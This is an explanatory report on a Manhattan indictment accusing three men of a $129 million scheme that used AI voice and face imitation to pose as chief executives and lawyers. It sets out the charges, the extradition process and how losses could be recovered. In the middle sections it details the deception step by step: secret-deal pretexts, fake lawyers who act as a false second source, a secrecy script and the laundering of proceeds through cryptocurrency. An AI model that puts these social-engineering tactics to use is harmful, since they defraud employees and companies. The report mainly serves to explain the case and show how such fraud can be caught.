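# How the $129 Million Soall–Hazan–Sheetrit Fraud Allegedly Used AI to Impersonate Executives and Lawyers

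## The charges and the three defendants

Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit are defendants in a federal fraud case in Manhattan. Prosecutors accuse them of using artificial intelligence to pose as company executives and lawyers, and of taking more than $129 million from companies in the United States and abroad between 2024 and 2026. *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) describes the alleged scheme in two stages. Someone posing as an executive allegedly asked an employee for help with a confidential financial matter, and others posing as lawyers then told the employee where to send the money. The payments went by wire transfer, which is fast and hard to reverse once the money has moved on.

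The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which prosecutes federal crimes in Manhattan and several nearby counties, announced the charges on November 5, 2026. Its press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), uses "super intelligence" for what news reports call AI. No trial has taken place.

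Frauds of this type had names well before voice cloning existed. Executive impersonation fraud, also called CEO fraud or fake president fraud, means posing as a company's senior officer to make an employee send money. Business email compromise is the FBI's category for frauds that use hijacked or imitated business communications to obtain payments. The two categories overlap, but a criminal who breaks into a supplier's mailbox and sends out an invoice with new bank details commits business email compromise without impersonating an executive. The Manhattan accusation fits both terms, since the alleged approach often began with an email in the chief executive's name and continued with a call. Sums in the tens of millions are not new either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants* concerns a business email compromise scheme that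 took more than $38 million.

Neither term is the name of a federal crime, so prosecutors have to charge the conduct under older, more general offences. They do this in an indictment, a formal accusation approved by a grand jury. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, who hear the prosecutors' evidence in private, normally without hearing from the defence. At least twelve must find probable cause to believe that the accused committed the crime. That is a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which a trial jury must find unanimously before it can convict. An indictment is not a finding of guilt, and all three men are presumed innocent unless a jury convicts them or they plead guilty.

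A court can seal an indictment, keeping it secret until it is unsealed, usually so that suspects do not flee or destroy evidence before the police arrest them. The dates in this case fit that purpose, because the last of the three arrests came about two months before the announcement.

### The defendants

Soall is 41. Prosecutors say he mainly impersonated British lawyers, using a handwritten script. Authorities in Spain arrested him on June 17, 2026. In the release, prosecutors list two aliases for him, "Seba Clarke" and "Rocky Balboa".

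Hazan, 54, allegedly specialized in laundering the proceeds. Authorities arrested him on August 5, also in Spain. His listed aliases are "Superman Cash", "Impossible Mission", "Fat Boy" and "Ron". Aliases can matter at trial because, if the evidence includes messages from "Ron", the government has to prove that Ron was Hazan.

Sheetrit, 42, has no listed alias. UK authorities arrested him on September 7. Public accounts are vaguer about his alleged role than about those of the other two defendants. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* describes him as helping with the laundering and with unspecified "other activities". *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) describes Hazan as in charge of the laundering and gives Sheetrit no separate role.

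News reports disagree about the men's nationalities and residences. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) describes Soall as "of" Marbella, in Spain, and the United Kingdom, Hazan as of Israel, and Sheetrit as of Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Edelson's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026) describes Soall as a resident of Marbella and the United Kingdom and Sheetrit as a resident of the Emirates. The Jerusalem Post calls Soall a dual Spanish-British national and Sheetrit a dual Israeli-Emirati one, while Greig calls Soall Spanish. Residence is the safer reading, particularly for Sheetrit, as the Emirates grant citizenship to few foreigners. The distinction has some practical importance for Soall because Spain has to decide whether to extradite him, and many extradition treaties give a state some discretion over handing over its own citizens.

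The sources also conflict on the arrest dates, but the release resolves this. It puts Soall's arrest on June 17 and Hazan's on August 5, and ABC News gives the same months. The Jerusalem Post gives July 17 for Soall and September 7 for Hazan. It also gives September 7 for Sheetrit, so its date for Hazan looks like a copying error.

In 2008 a federal court in Manhattan convicted Hazan of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. Greig shortens this to bank fraud, which is a different offence. The conviction is not evidence that he did what prosecutors now allege, and federal rules of evidence bar them from using it merely to suggest that he has a criminal character. A judge may admit it for a narrower purpose, such as showing knowledge or intent. It might also count at sentencing if a jury convicted him again, but the federal guidelines generally exclude from the criminal-history score any sentence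 imposed more than 15 years before the new offence began, unless the defendant was still in prison for it within those 15 years. The alleged scheme began about 16 years after Hazan's conviction.

### The seven counts

*Three Charged in $129 Million AI CEO Impersonation Scheme* (Smith, 2026) describes a seven-count indictment. All three men face every count, and a jury would decide each one separately. *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), an anonymous blog post, has the fullest public list of the counts, taken from the release.

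| Offence | Counts | Maximum for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Wire fraud | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Aggravated identity theft | 2 | 2 years | 4 years |
| Money laundering conspiracy | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Money laundering | 2 | 20 years | 40 years |
| All counts | 7 | | 104 years |

An anonymous blog is a weak source for a legal document, but its list of charges is consistent with the reported maximum sentences. Greig reports that each man faces up to 104 years. The Associated Press story published by ABC News as *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) gives the maximum as two years for aggravated identity theft and 20 years for every other charge. Seven counts can total 104 years only if five carry 20 years and two are for aggravated identity theft.

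Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception about something that matters, an intent to defraud, and the use of an interstate or international electronic communication to carry out the scheme. A single email, phone call or bank transfer is enough for the last element, and the scheme does not have to succeed.

A person commits aggravated identity theft by knowingly using someone else's means of identification, without lawful authority, in the course of certain other felonies, including wire fraud. The statutory definition of "means of identification" includes names and voice prints. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowed the offence, holding that the misuse of identity must be central to what makes the conduct criminal. Using a real chief executive's name to obtain a payment would seem to meet that test easily.

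The form of money laundering that carries a 20-year maximum sentence requires a person to make a transaction with the proceeds of a listed crime, knowing that the money came from crime. The person must also have a further purpose or knowledge, such as knowing that the transaction is meant to conceal where the money came from or who controls it. Prosecutors say the group converted the payments into cryptocurrency to conceal these facts.

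For the two conspiracy counts, the government must prove that a defendant knowingly joined a plan to commit the crime, but not that he carried out every step. This helps explain how men accused of moving money can face the same fraud and identity theft charges as the man accused of speaking to victims. Federal law also allows a jury to hold a member of a conspiracy responsible for crimes his partners committed to further it, if he could reasonably have foreseen them.

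The use of AI is not an element of any of these offences. A jury could convict on all seven counts even if it decided that the callers had only imitated a voice well and used a stolen name. The government may still want to prove that the callers used AI, to explain why employees believed them.

ABC News, citing the indictment, dates the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026. The release's "between 2024 and 2026" and the Associated Press's "more than a year and a half" are consistent with those dates. Smith gives the same months as ABC News but links to its report, so Smith's account should not count as independent confirmation.

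The total of 104 years is a poor guide to the sentence any of the men would receive if convicted. It is the maximum term for every count, served one after another. A federal judge begins with the sentencing guidelines, which are advisory. In a fraud case, the recommended range depends heavily on the size of the loss, and also on factors such as the defendant's role and criminal record. Terms for related counts usually run at the same time, though the guidelines provide for consecutive terms when the recommended total is longer than any single count allows. With an alleged loss of $129 million, the recommended sentence could be severe, but it could differ considerably between defendants.

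Aggravated identity theft carries a fixed two-year term, which the judge must add to the sentence for the underlying fraud. If there are two such counts, the judge may let their terms overlap.

### Extradition and the response of the defence

The charges cannot go before a jury until the defendants are in the United States. On November 5, American extradition requests for all three men were pending. Spain will decide whether to hand over Soall and Hazan. Its National Court examines extradition requests, and the government makes the final decision. The United Kingdom will decide on Sheetrit. Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers* describes one of the defendants as facing extradition from London. British courts rule on whether the legal conditions for extradition are met, such as whether the alleged conduct would also be a crime in Britain, and leave the question of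 guilt to the American trial.

In a similar case, Manpreet Kohli, the British-based head of a cryptocurrency company, lost his fight in August 2026 against extradition to the United States on charges of wire fraud and market manipulation, according to Reuters' *Cryptocurrency chief facing extradition from UK to US on fraud charges* (2026). In August 2025, a federal grand jury in Connecticut indicted Saul Shalev, a dual American-Israeli national, over an alleged fraud on small businesses and lenders. Spanish authorities arrested him in Barcelona that September at the request of the United States, and the U.S. Department of Justice later announced that he had appeared before a judge in Connecticut, who ordered his detention. These cases show that extradition to the United States is possible from both Britain and Spain, but they don't indicate how long Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit might take to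 arrive or whether a court will find an obstacle particular to one of them.

The extradition rulings could also reduce the charges. Under the usual treaty rule, a country may try an extradited defendant only for the offences for which he was surrendered. If a Spanish or British court refused surrender on one count, that count would ordinarily be dropped for that defendant, and the 104 years would shrink.

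More people could be charged. Prosecutors describe other, unnamed members of the conspiracy, including people who controlled the bank accounts that received the money. A grand jury can add defendants or charges through a superseding indictment. The FBI has asked other companies that may have been victims to come forward.

The three defendants would normally enter pleas at arraignment, the hearing at which a court formally presents the charges, which would follow their extradition. When the charges became public, lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately answer an email from the Associated Press, which could not establish whether Hazan had a lawyer. Silence on the day of an announcement is ordinary and implies nothing about guilt, but it means the first news reports rest on the prosecutors' account, without a response from the defence.

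## How the alleged deception worked, from first message to wire instruction

Large companies normally require several checks before they send a payment. Under second approval, one employee enters the payment and another must approve it before it goes out. If the payee is new or the bank details have changed, staff should also make a call-back check, confirming the request with the requester on a number or channel already known to be genuine. Prosecutors describe a series of messages and calls that persuaded employees to send the money themselves. None of the published accounts of the indictment mentions hacking into a payment system.

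The indictment describes these messages and calls in more detail than the press release. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (2026), a blog post by company founder Markus Brinsa, quotes several passages from the indictment and cites it as a superseding indictment. The main news reports don't quote any employee who took a call, so what employees thought at each step can only be inferred from what prosecutors say the callers did.

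### Choosing the employee

The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to prosecutors, the group began by choosing which employees to approach. Accounts differ on whom it chose. The Associated Press, in a story published by ABC News, reports that the group often targeted accounting departments, and *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) also names accounts staff as the usual targets. Greig writes of "lower-level employees", while Jamie McDonald, the U.S. Attorney in Manhattan, said that the defendants deceived "corporate executives".

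Brinsa, who draws on the indictment, gives the most precise description of the targets, who were typically people in accounting with enough authority to approve a large wire. Edelson likewise describes employees who could transfer large sums. This is compatible with most of the other accounts, since someone who can release several million dollars ranks above a junior clerk but well below a chief executive. McDonald's phrase fits less well, unless some of the people deceived were finance directors or other senior officers, which the published accounts do not establish.

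The authority to approve a payment matters because an employee without it would have had to take the request to a superior, who might have asked questions. Accounting staff at a large company also tend to know their chief executive more from meetings and videos than from conversation, so they could probably recognize the voice, but few would know how the chief executive talks about a payment in private.

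None of the accounts explains how the group identified the right people. The indictment alleges that it targeted thousands of companies, so it is unlikely to have studied each one in depth. The Hebrew version of Edelson's article, *ה"מנכ"ל" הורה, העובדים העבירו מיליונים* (2026), reports that dozens of companies lost money. If both figures are right, more than 95 percent of the targeted companies lost nothing, though some may have received only a single email. Because the payments were in the millions, the method could be profitable even if it rarely succeeded.

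### The message and the secret deal

The employee would usually first see a message in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential financial transaction. Fraud investigators use the term "pretext" for a false story like this that gives the target a reason to act.

Chief executives rarely write directly to someone in accounting about a payment, but a secret deal explained why one would. In a real acquisition, few people know about the deal before the announcement, outside lawyers run much of the process, and large sums can go to payees the company has never dealt with. The pretext also defeated the usual check for an invoice, purchase order or contract, because an employee would not expect to find the paperwork for a secret deal in the accounting department's files.

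According to Edelson's account of the charges, the group sometimes sent its messages through e-signature services such as DocuSign, which companies use to send contracts for signing online. Many companies train staff to check a sender's address for a misspelling or an unfamiliar domain. Here, that check would have confirmed that the service was genuine but revealed little about who was using it, because e-signature services normally send notifications from their own addresses.

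In at least one case, the message came with a nondisclosure agreement, a contract to keep information secret. Lewis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Stupidity*, writes that the false lawyers had employees sign such agreements. The group may have used both approaches, or Lewis may have compressed the sequence. A signed agreement makes silence look like a legal duty rather than a favour to the boss. The duty would not have been real, because courts do not enforce a contract against someone the other side tricked into signing it, but an employee could rely on that only after discovering the fraud.

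In a genuine acquisition, the finance director and the general counsel (the company's most senior in-house lawyer) normally know about the deal, so an employee who has to pay for it should be able to confirm it with one of them. If the person requesting the payment forbids the employee to check with anyone else at the company, the request is suspicious, whatever the stated reason.

### The call from the chief executive

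After the message, the group would try to get the employee on a phone or video call. Prosecutors say the callers used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and, at times, face. An employee who doubted the email would then hear what sounded like the chief executive repeating the request.

Employees who get a strange email from the boss are usually advised to speak to the boss, and a call like this could make an employee feel they had already done so. But it was not a call-back check, in which the employee places the call using a number from an independent source, such as the company directory. An impostor could answer that call only by controlling the real chief executive's phone line. If the caller rings the employee, or the message supplies the number or video link, the employee reaches whoever sent the message. Even a perfect voice imitation therefore does little to weaken a call-back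 check, though a mediocre one may succeed when nobody makes the check.

Lewis is right that a phone call to the real boss might have foiled the scheme, but the claim that apparently nobody thought to make one goes beyond the evidence. The victims prosecutors list are companies that lost money. If the group did approach thousands of others, some employees may well have stopped the attempt by calling their chief executive. The published accounts give no count of failed attempts and, with one partial exception in New York, no description of them.

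### The lawyer as a false second source

The false chief executive then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a large international firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. Someone else in the operation, or the same people in a new role, played the lawyer. According to Brinsa, the indictment alleges that the group usually posed as real lawyers, often from the world's 50 largest firms.

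If the employee had looked up the lawyer's name online, they would probably have found a biography on the firm's website. That would have shown that the lawyer existed, but not that the lawyer was the person on the phone. To confirm that, the employee would have had to call the main number on the firm's website and ask for the lawyer by name.

An employee who accepted that the voice was the chief executive's might still wonder whether a secret payment outside normal procedure was proper. Imitating the chief executive could not settle that doubt, but a lawyer from a prominent firm could, by assuring the employee that the payment was proper. As Brinsa points out, a lawyer who already knows about the deal can also sound like someone vouching for it independently.

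The lawyer's confirmation was not independent because the impostor had supplied the contact. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee puts the chance of fraud at 10 percent after the chief executive's call. The lawyer will confirm the deal if it is real, and will also confirm it if it is a fraud, because the lawyer is then part of it. Since the confirmation is equally likely in both cases, it should leave the employee's estimate at 10 percent.

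Now suppose that the employee calls the law firm on its published number instead. The real lawyer would almost never confirm a deal that did not exist. If that happened in one fraud out of a hundred, through some misunderstanding, and the lawyer always confirmed a real deal, a confirmation would reduce the chance of fraud from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent:

(0.10 × 0.01) ÷ (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.001

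Both calls would sound much the same to the employee. They differ in value only because the fraudsters control one of the numbers.

In most accounts, the false chief executive told the employee to contact the lawyer. This may have added to the effect, because making that call would have felt more like checking than receiving another one would. In *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, Heaton (2026) has the lawyer call the employee ten minutes after the chief executive does, but this is an imagined typical case, and none of the reports on the indictment gives such an interval.

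A lawyer was also easier to impersonate. The employee would usually have known the chief executive's voice but had probably never heard the lawyer's, so a plausible professional manner could be enough. Greig reports that the group used AI to look and sound like the lawyers as well, but few employees would have had anything to compare any imitation with.

### The "Lawyer Call" script

The handwritten script that prosecutors attribute to Soall, titled "Lawyer Call", is the most detailed public evidence of what a fake lawyer planned to say. The U.S. Attorney's Office says he used it to seem like a real attorney. Bot Mutiny and Woollacott report that it also contained language meant to dissuade employees from discussing the matter with colleagues.

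In one of two passages Brinsa describes, the false lawyer says that the company being acquired has publicly traded shares, so confidentiality matters even more than usual for legal and regulatory reasons. The passage also mentions insider trading, the offence of trading shares on important information the public does not have.

This argument is hard for someone without legal training to dismiss, because insider trading law is a real reason to keep an acquisition secret. The law restricts trading on inside information and passing it on improperly, but it does not stop an employee from confirming a payment with the company's general counsel or finance director, who would have to know about a genuine acquisition.

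The other passage tells the false lawyer what to say if the employee asks whether anyone else at the company has signed a nondisclosure agreement. The lawyer is to answer that nobody has yet, and that the chief executive had expected the employee to ask. An employee who asks this is probably looking for a colleague to talk to, and the answer rules out everyone. It also suggests that the lawyer and the chief executive have discussed this employee, so each impostor makes the other more credible.

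The script has "XYZ" in place of the chief executive's name, which suggests that its author meant to use it at more than one company. It is evidence of preparation, but the published accounts do not say where investigators found it or whether any employee remembers hearing these lines. To use it against Soall, prosecutors would also have to persuade a jury that it was his.

Heaton argues that the second voice "was there to stop anyone checking". The script partly supports this, but according to ABC News's account of the indictment, the lawyers also had a simpler purpose, which was to convince the employee that the transaction was real. The two purposes reinforced each other, because an employee who believed the lawyer had less reason to consult a colleague, and was less likely to begin doubting the lawyer without doing so.

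### Authority, secrecy and the absence of reported threats

The documented pressure came mainly from the chief executive's authority and the demand for secrecy. Lewis observes that companies condition employees to follow the boss's orders rather than question them. Secrecy made this worse because the usual way to resolve a doubt about an order is to ask someone else. In Brinsa's reading of the script, even quietly asking a colleague would have felt like going around the chief executive.

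The published accounts do not describe callers threatening anyone, for example with dismissal, or setting deadlines or demanding haste. The New York case comes closest to urgency, because the first message proposed a call later the same day. The reference to insider trading might have made an employee afraid that talking would break the law, but the accounts describe no caller threatening prosecution. Individual calls may have been harsher than these short accounts suggest.

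The apparent lack of hurry could make this kind of fraud harder to recognize. In its general advice on business email compromise, the FBI warns about requesters who press for quick action. A polite caller who asks for discretion and leaves time for a conversation with a lawyer would not fit that warning. A request for secrecy would be a more useful sign here, particularly when the same person wants money sent to a new account.

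### The wire instruction

The supposed lawyer, not the supposed chief executive, told the employee where to send the money. This would have seemed normal, since lawyers often handle the payments that complete an acquisition. It also spared the person imitating the chief executive, whose voice the employee knew, from having to discuss the banking details.

By this point the employee might have accepted the deal but still had doubts about the unfamiliar account. Accounting staff usually check bank details against earlier payments, but a new deal had none. Asking the lawyer to confirm the details would not have helped, because the lawyer had supplied them. Brinsa proposes that someone who was not on the call confirm the receiving account, using information the callers did not provide. This would help even if the first employee remained convinced.

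Passwords and login codes offered no protection either, because they are meant to keep outsiders from issuing payment orders, and this order came from an authorized employee. The company's bank might still have noticed an unusual amount or destination, but if it had called the employee to ask about the payment, the employee might well have confirmed it.

The name on the payment is a weak safeguard too. Under American law, a bank that receives a wire can generally rely on the account number alone, unless it knows that the account belongs to someone other than the named payee. Some countries have systems that check the name against the account before a transfer, but these mostly cover domestic or regional payments.

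### The October 2024 attempt in New York

The clearest public example of the method is an attempt that failed. On October 8, 2024, about three months after the alleged scheme began, an employee at a New York investment bank received an email written as though from the chief executive. Brinsa reports that it arrived through an e-signature service, with a nondisclosure agreement attached. The email described a deal already under way and named an outside lawyer to call to arrange a "compliance call" later that day.

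Edelson tells the same story but calls the company an investment firm and does not give the day. Edelson and Brinsa also quote the email in slightly different words. Edelson's article first appeared in Hebrew, so its quotations were probably translated twice, and Brinsa's wording is likely closer to the original.

The order of events differs a little from the general pattern because the first message already named the lawyer, so the employee did not need to speak to a fake chief executive before getting the referral. The email also presented the next step as a safeguard. A bank employee would be used to cooperating with compliance staff, who make sure that the company follows the law and its own rules.

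Neither account establishes whether the compliance call took place, who spoke on it or whether the employee ever heard an imitation of the chief executive. The case is good evidence for the false message, the secrecy and the referral to a lawyer, but much weaker evidence for AI's role, because the email and a human impostor on the phone might have been enough to deceive the employee.

The deceived employee authorized a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's operations department stopped the payment. Operations, or the back office, processes and records transactions after someone else has agreed to them. Its staff normally check that a payment has the right approvals and supporting documents and that the details make sense. Unlike the employee, they had presumably not spent the day discussing a secret deal with people posing as a chief executive and a lawyer.

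It is unknown how the back office caught the payment. Brinsa notes that the indictment mentions the back office in only half a sentence and doesn't explain its decision. The staff might have questioned the new payee, found a document missing or called the real chief executive, or an automatic alert might have held the payment. Edelson writes that they stopped it "at the last moment", which suggests a narrow escape, but if the bank routinely reviewed such payments before release, this may have been the usual point for catching a bad one.

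Brinsa compares this case with that of a Rhode Island bank that prosecutors say lost a similar amount about a month later. In both cases the callers deceived their target, but in New York someone later in the process prevented the loss. The comparison is a reasonable argument for giving a second person the power to hold a payment, but it would be stronger if the public record showed how the Rhode Island bank approved its transfer. That bank may have had no second approval, or its second approver may have relied on the first employee's assurance that the deal was real.

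## The payments, the named victims and the laundering

Prosecutors give an exact loss for six companies, including the Rhode Island bank, and identify each only by its industry and the location of its headquarters. ABC News lists the amounts, citing the indictment.

| Company | Headquarters | Alleged loss |
|---|---|---|
| Financial technology company | United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company | Florida | $5,242,747 |
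| Hospital system | Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company | Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system | California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank | Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |
| Total | | $31,943,796 |

Some news reports shorten these figures differently, which makes them look inconsistent. Greig truncates the Rhode Island loss to $2.6 million, while Li rounds it to about $2.7 million.

The six losses add up to about a quarter of the alleged $129 million. Three of the six companies are in finance, and they account for about 59 percent of the itemised money, so working in an industry that handles large payments every day was evidently not enough protection. These examples can't show whether the group preferred financial companies, because prosecutors chose them and have not explained how. Prosecutors have not publicly described the victims who lost the other $97 million.

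None of the published accounts includes a statement from a victim. Companies often have no duty to announce such a loss. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about material events, meaning those important to a reasonable investor, but a $5 million loss may not be material to a large company. Banks report suspected fraud to the government, but those reports are confidential. The two hospital systems are the most likely to leave a public record, because many American hospitals are non-profits, which must generally disclose on their public tax returns any theft of more than $250,000 that they discover. Prosecutors do not say whether these two are non-profits.

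### The release's two totals

The U.S. Department of Justice's press release puts the fraud at $129 million in its headline, "more than $100 million" in its opening paragraph and "more than $129 million" further down. WCBM's *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence* (2026), a radio station's reprint of a news article, gives the figure as "more than $120 million" in its first sentence.

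These figures are consistent, since a fraud of $129 million is also a fraud of more than $100 million. Prosecutors do not explain the lower figure, which is probably loose rounding. Nothing suggests that they are less sure of the other $29 million or that the two totals refer to different schemes. Together, the higher total and ABC News's "nearly $130 million" put the alleged loss between $129 million and $130 million.

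Prosecutors describe the total as money the group stole, so it should exclude failed attempts such as the $2.85 million payment that the New York investment firm stopped. The published accounts do not make clear whether it also excludes money that banks later froze or returned.

### How many companies may have lost money

The average of the six listed losses is about $5.3 million. If the remaining losses were of the same average size, the number of other victims would be:

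($129,000,000 − $31,943,796) ÷ $5,323,966 ≈ 18

That would make about 24 companies in all. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the listed losses are typical. The UK company's loss is more than twice any other on the list and raises the average. Without it, the average falls to about $4.1 million and the estimate rises to about 30 companies. If prosecutors listed the largest losses and the unlisted ones averaged half as much, there would be about 42 victims. One or two very large losses among the unlisted companies would lower the estimate.

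The summary under the headline of Edelson's Hebrew article refers to "dozens" of companies, but the Hebrew word literally means "tens", so it fits an estimate of 24 about as well as one of 42. The summary does not attribute the number to prosecutors, and it may be the journalist's own inference.

The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reports that the indictment says the defendants targeted thousands of companies, which can reasonably be read as at least 2,000. If 24 of 2,000 companies lost money, the success rate was 1.2 percent, and the scheme would still have brought in an average of $64,500 per company targeted. If the group targeted 5,000, the success rate was about 0.5 percent and the average would have been $25,800.

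These percentages do not measure how convincing the calls were. A "targeted" company might be one where an employee spoke to someone impersonating the chief executive, or one where an email went unread. A company can also be deceived without losing money, as happened at the New York investment firm. No published account gives the figures needed to judge how persuasive the impostors were, which are how many employees took a call and how many of those then tried to pay.

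News reports can make it hard to distinguish the companies whose employees the group approached from those that lost the $129 million. WCBM calls both "Victim Companies". The Associated Press mentions the thousands of targets and begins the next sentence with "Their victims", so a hurried reader could conclude that thousands of companies paid. That is very unlikely, because $129 million spread over even 2,000 companies would average $64,500 each, and the smallest loss on the list is about 40 times that.

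### From the receiving accounts to cryptocurrency

The false lawyers directed the payments to accounts in at least nine countries. Li names five in the European Union (Austria, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain) as well as China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. According to The Jerusalem Post, other conspirators, whom prosecutors have not identified, controlled the accounts. No published report matches a victim to a country or gives the amount sent to each country, so the list doesn't show where most of the money went.

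Using accounts in many countries would have let the group give the next victim a different account if a bank closed one. It would also have forced investigators to request records from several governments, each with its own rules on bank secrecy and legal assistance.

It isn't clear how the account holders persuaded banks to accept them as customers. The IRS, the U.S. tax agency, describes an email fraud case in Albany, New York, in which conspirators registered business names copied from real companies around the world and opened bank accounts in those names, so that incoming payments appeared to be going to genuine companies. That investigation began when a local financial institution on the receiving side alerted the FBI to a series of suspicious account openings and transactions.

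Once the money arrived, the group allegedly converted it into cryptocurrency and divided it among the three defendants and others. The published accounts omit which cryptocurrency and exchanges were involved and how long the conversion took.

### Why the money is hard to recover

A company that discovers the fraud can ask its bank to recall the wire. The bank contacts the receiving bank, which may be able to freeze whatever is still in the account, but the money may already be gone. An earlier court document, *Indictment USA v. Habeeb Audu Alade Kazeem Sodiq et al*, describes a restaurant chain that sent nearly $2 million to a false supplier's account and conspirators who quickly wired the money on to other banks. After each transfer, the victim needs the help of another bank, possibly in another country.

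The first few days therefore matter most, and the FBI's procedure for stopping international wires has generally required a report within 72 hours. The demand for secrecy probably also helped the fraudsters by delaying reports. An employee who believed the deal was real had no reason to report the payment, and few colleagues knew enough to become suspicious. A company might have discovered the fraud only when someone mentioned the deal to the real chief executive or tried to enter it in the accounts.

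Converting the money into cryptocurrency also makes it harder to recover, because a bank can't recall money that has left the banking system. On most cryptocurrency networks, nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer. To take the coins back, the authorities need either the secret key that controls them or the cooperation of a company that holds them.

Investigators can often still trace stolen funds after they are converted to cryptocurrency, because most networks keep a public record of every transfer. The record shows addresses without names, but an exchange that checks its customers' identities may be able to identify the owner. Some exchanges and issuers can also freeze coins. Even so, investigators may learn where the money went long before they can seize it, and sometimes they can never seize it.

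Criminals converted stolen money into other forms long before cryptocurrency. In a $215 million fraud described by the U.S. Department of Justice, a business owner accepted cashier's checks from conspirators who presented false identification. When it became too risky to take checks in individuals' names, he took checks payable to shell companies the conspirators controlled. The aim was to hide who owned the money, and prosecutors allege much the same purpose in the Manhattan case. Cryptocurrency can do this faster, across borders and without an in-person transaction.

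Bot Mutiny notes that prosecutors do not say in the release whether anyone has recovered any of the money. The news reports do not mention a seizure or repayment either. Banks may have returned some of the money privately, and investigators may have frozen accounts under sealed orders. If a jury convicts the defendants, the judge will normally have to order them to repay the victims and can also order them to forfeit their proceeds. The victims would still receive only what the authorities could find. Some companies may have insurance against this kind of fraud, which would reduce their losses without recovering any of the money.

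### The alleged launderers and Hazan's boasts

Prosecutors accuse both Hazan and Sheetrit of laundering the proceeds and give Hazan the larger role. The Jerusalem Post reports that he is accused of being responsible for much of the laundering, which he could have done without directing anyone else. Greig's account goes further and puts him in charge of it. The difference could affect Hazan's sentence if a jury convicted him, because the federal guidelines recommend longer terms for people who organize or lead a crime. The published reports don't describe any particular transfer or account linked to Sheetrit, so it's hard to judge the strength of the laundering case against him.

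The business history Edelson reports does little to support the charges. Hazan was once a director of a British information technology consultancy, which closed in 2021, at least two and a half years before the alleged scheme began. Sheetrit founded a digital marketing company and has displayed luxury cars and a $200,000 computer. Expensive possessions are weak evidence of laundering when their owner has a business that might have paid for them. Prosecutors would need to trace the money from a victim to him or show in some other way that he handled it. None of the published accounts alleges that either company was involved in the fraud.

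Citing the indictment, Edelson reports that Hazan allegedly boasted of having laundered money since 1994, including more than $400 million in the previous three years. He also allegedly called himself "number one all over the world" among professional money launderers. Bot Mutiny's summary of the release contains the same claims.

Greig instead reports a boast of laundering $400 million since 1994, which appears to mistakenly combine the two claims. Laundering $400 million over three years would average about $133 million a year, compared with about $12.5 million a year from 1994 to 2026.

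The $400 million that Hazan allegedly claimed to have handled over three years is not an estimate of the size of this fraud. Even if he had handled the entire $129 million in that time, more than $271 million would have had to come from elsewhere, and the published accounts do not identify another source.

A boast like this can still be useful evidence. American rules generally let prosecutors use a defendant's own statements against him, and a man who calls himself a professional money launderer would struggle to argue that he thought the transfers were ordinary business. As with Hazan's 2008 conviction, though, a judge might limit how the jury could use statements about earlier crimes.

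The boast is much weaker evidence of the amount. Someone who sells laundering services has an obvious reason to exaggerate his experience, and the published accounts do not establish who heard the claim or whether anyone recorded it. The boast also does not connect Hazan to any of the six listed payments. Prosecutors would need bank and cryptocurrency records, messages or testimony from a participant to show that connection.

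## What the AI is said to have done, and what experiments show about cloned voices and faces

Prosecutors give exact dollar amounts for six stolen payments but describe the AI in only a few sentences. They allege that the group used it to imitate the voices, and sometimes the images, of executives and lawyers on calls with employees.

Bot Mutiny points out that prosecutors do not name the software in the press release or explain how the imitation worked. News reports on the indictment don't provide those details either, and they do not establish where the group got samples of the executives' voices, how many calls used AI or whether anyone recorded one. Samples would probably have been easy to find, since chief executives often speak at length in interviews, at conferences and on public earnings calls, but that is a guess about this case.

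Without the number of AI calls, it is unclear how much of the $129 million involved AI imitation. Prosecutors attribute the whole sum to a scheme that used AI, which could be true whether an imitation preceded every payment or some employees paid after only an email and a conversation with someone posing as a lawyer.

### Whether the lawyer calls needed AI

Accounts of the indictment differ in how much of the impersonation of lawyers they attribute to AI. ABC News reports that the group used AI to imitate the voices of both executives and attorneys, and Woollacott also includes attorneys. Greig adds that the group used AI to imitate the lawyers' appearance. Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, mentions AI only for the calls impersonating the chief executive.

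The most likely explanation is that prosecutors say in general terms that the group used AI to imitate both, and mention AI again only when they describe the chief executive's calls. If so, Greig may have applied the general statement to a step where prosecutors don't mention AI.

Someone posing as a lawyer on the phone had little need for AI, because the employee had probably never heard the real lawyer's voice. Soall, who lives partly in the United Kingdom, may not have needed help with a British accent. His alleged handwritten script suggests that a person was speaking, although he could have read it aloud while software changed his voice.

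Software could still have let one man play several lawyers, or disguised his voice in case investigators might later compare it with a recording. The need would have been greater on video than on the phone, because law firms usually publish photographs of their lawyers, and an employee could have compared the face on the screen with the one on the firm's website. None of the published accounts describes a particular video call with a false lawyer.

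### The phrase "super intelligence"

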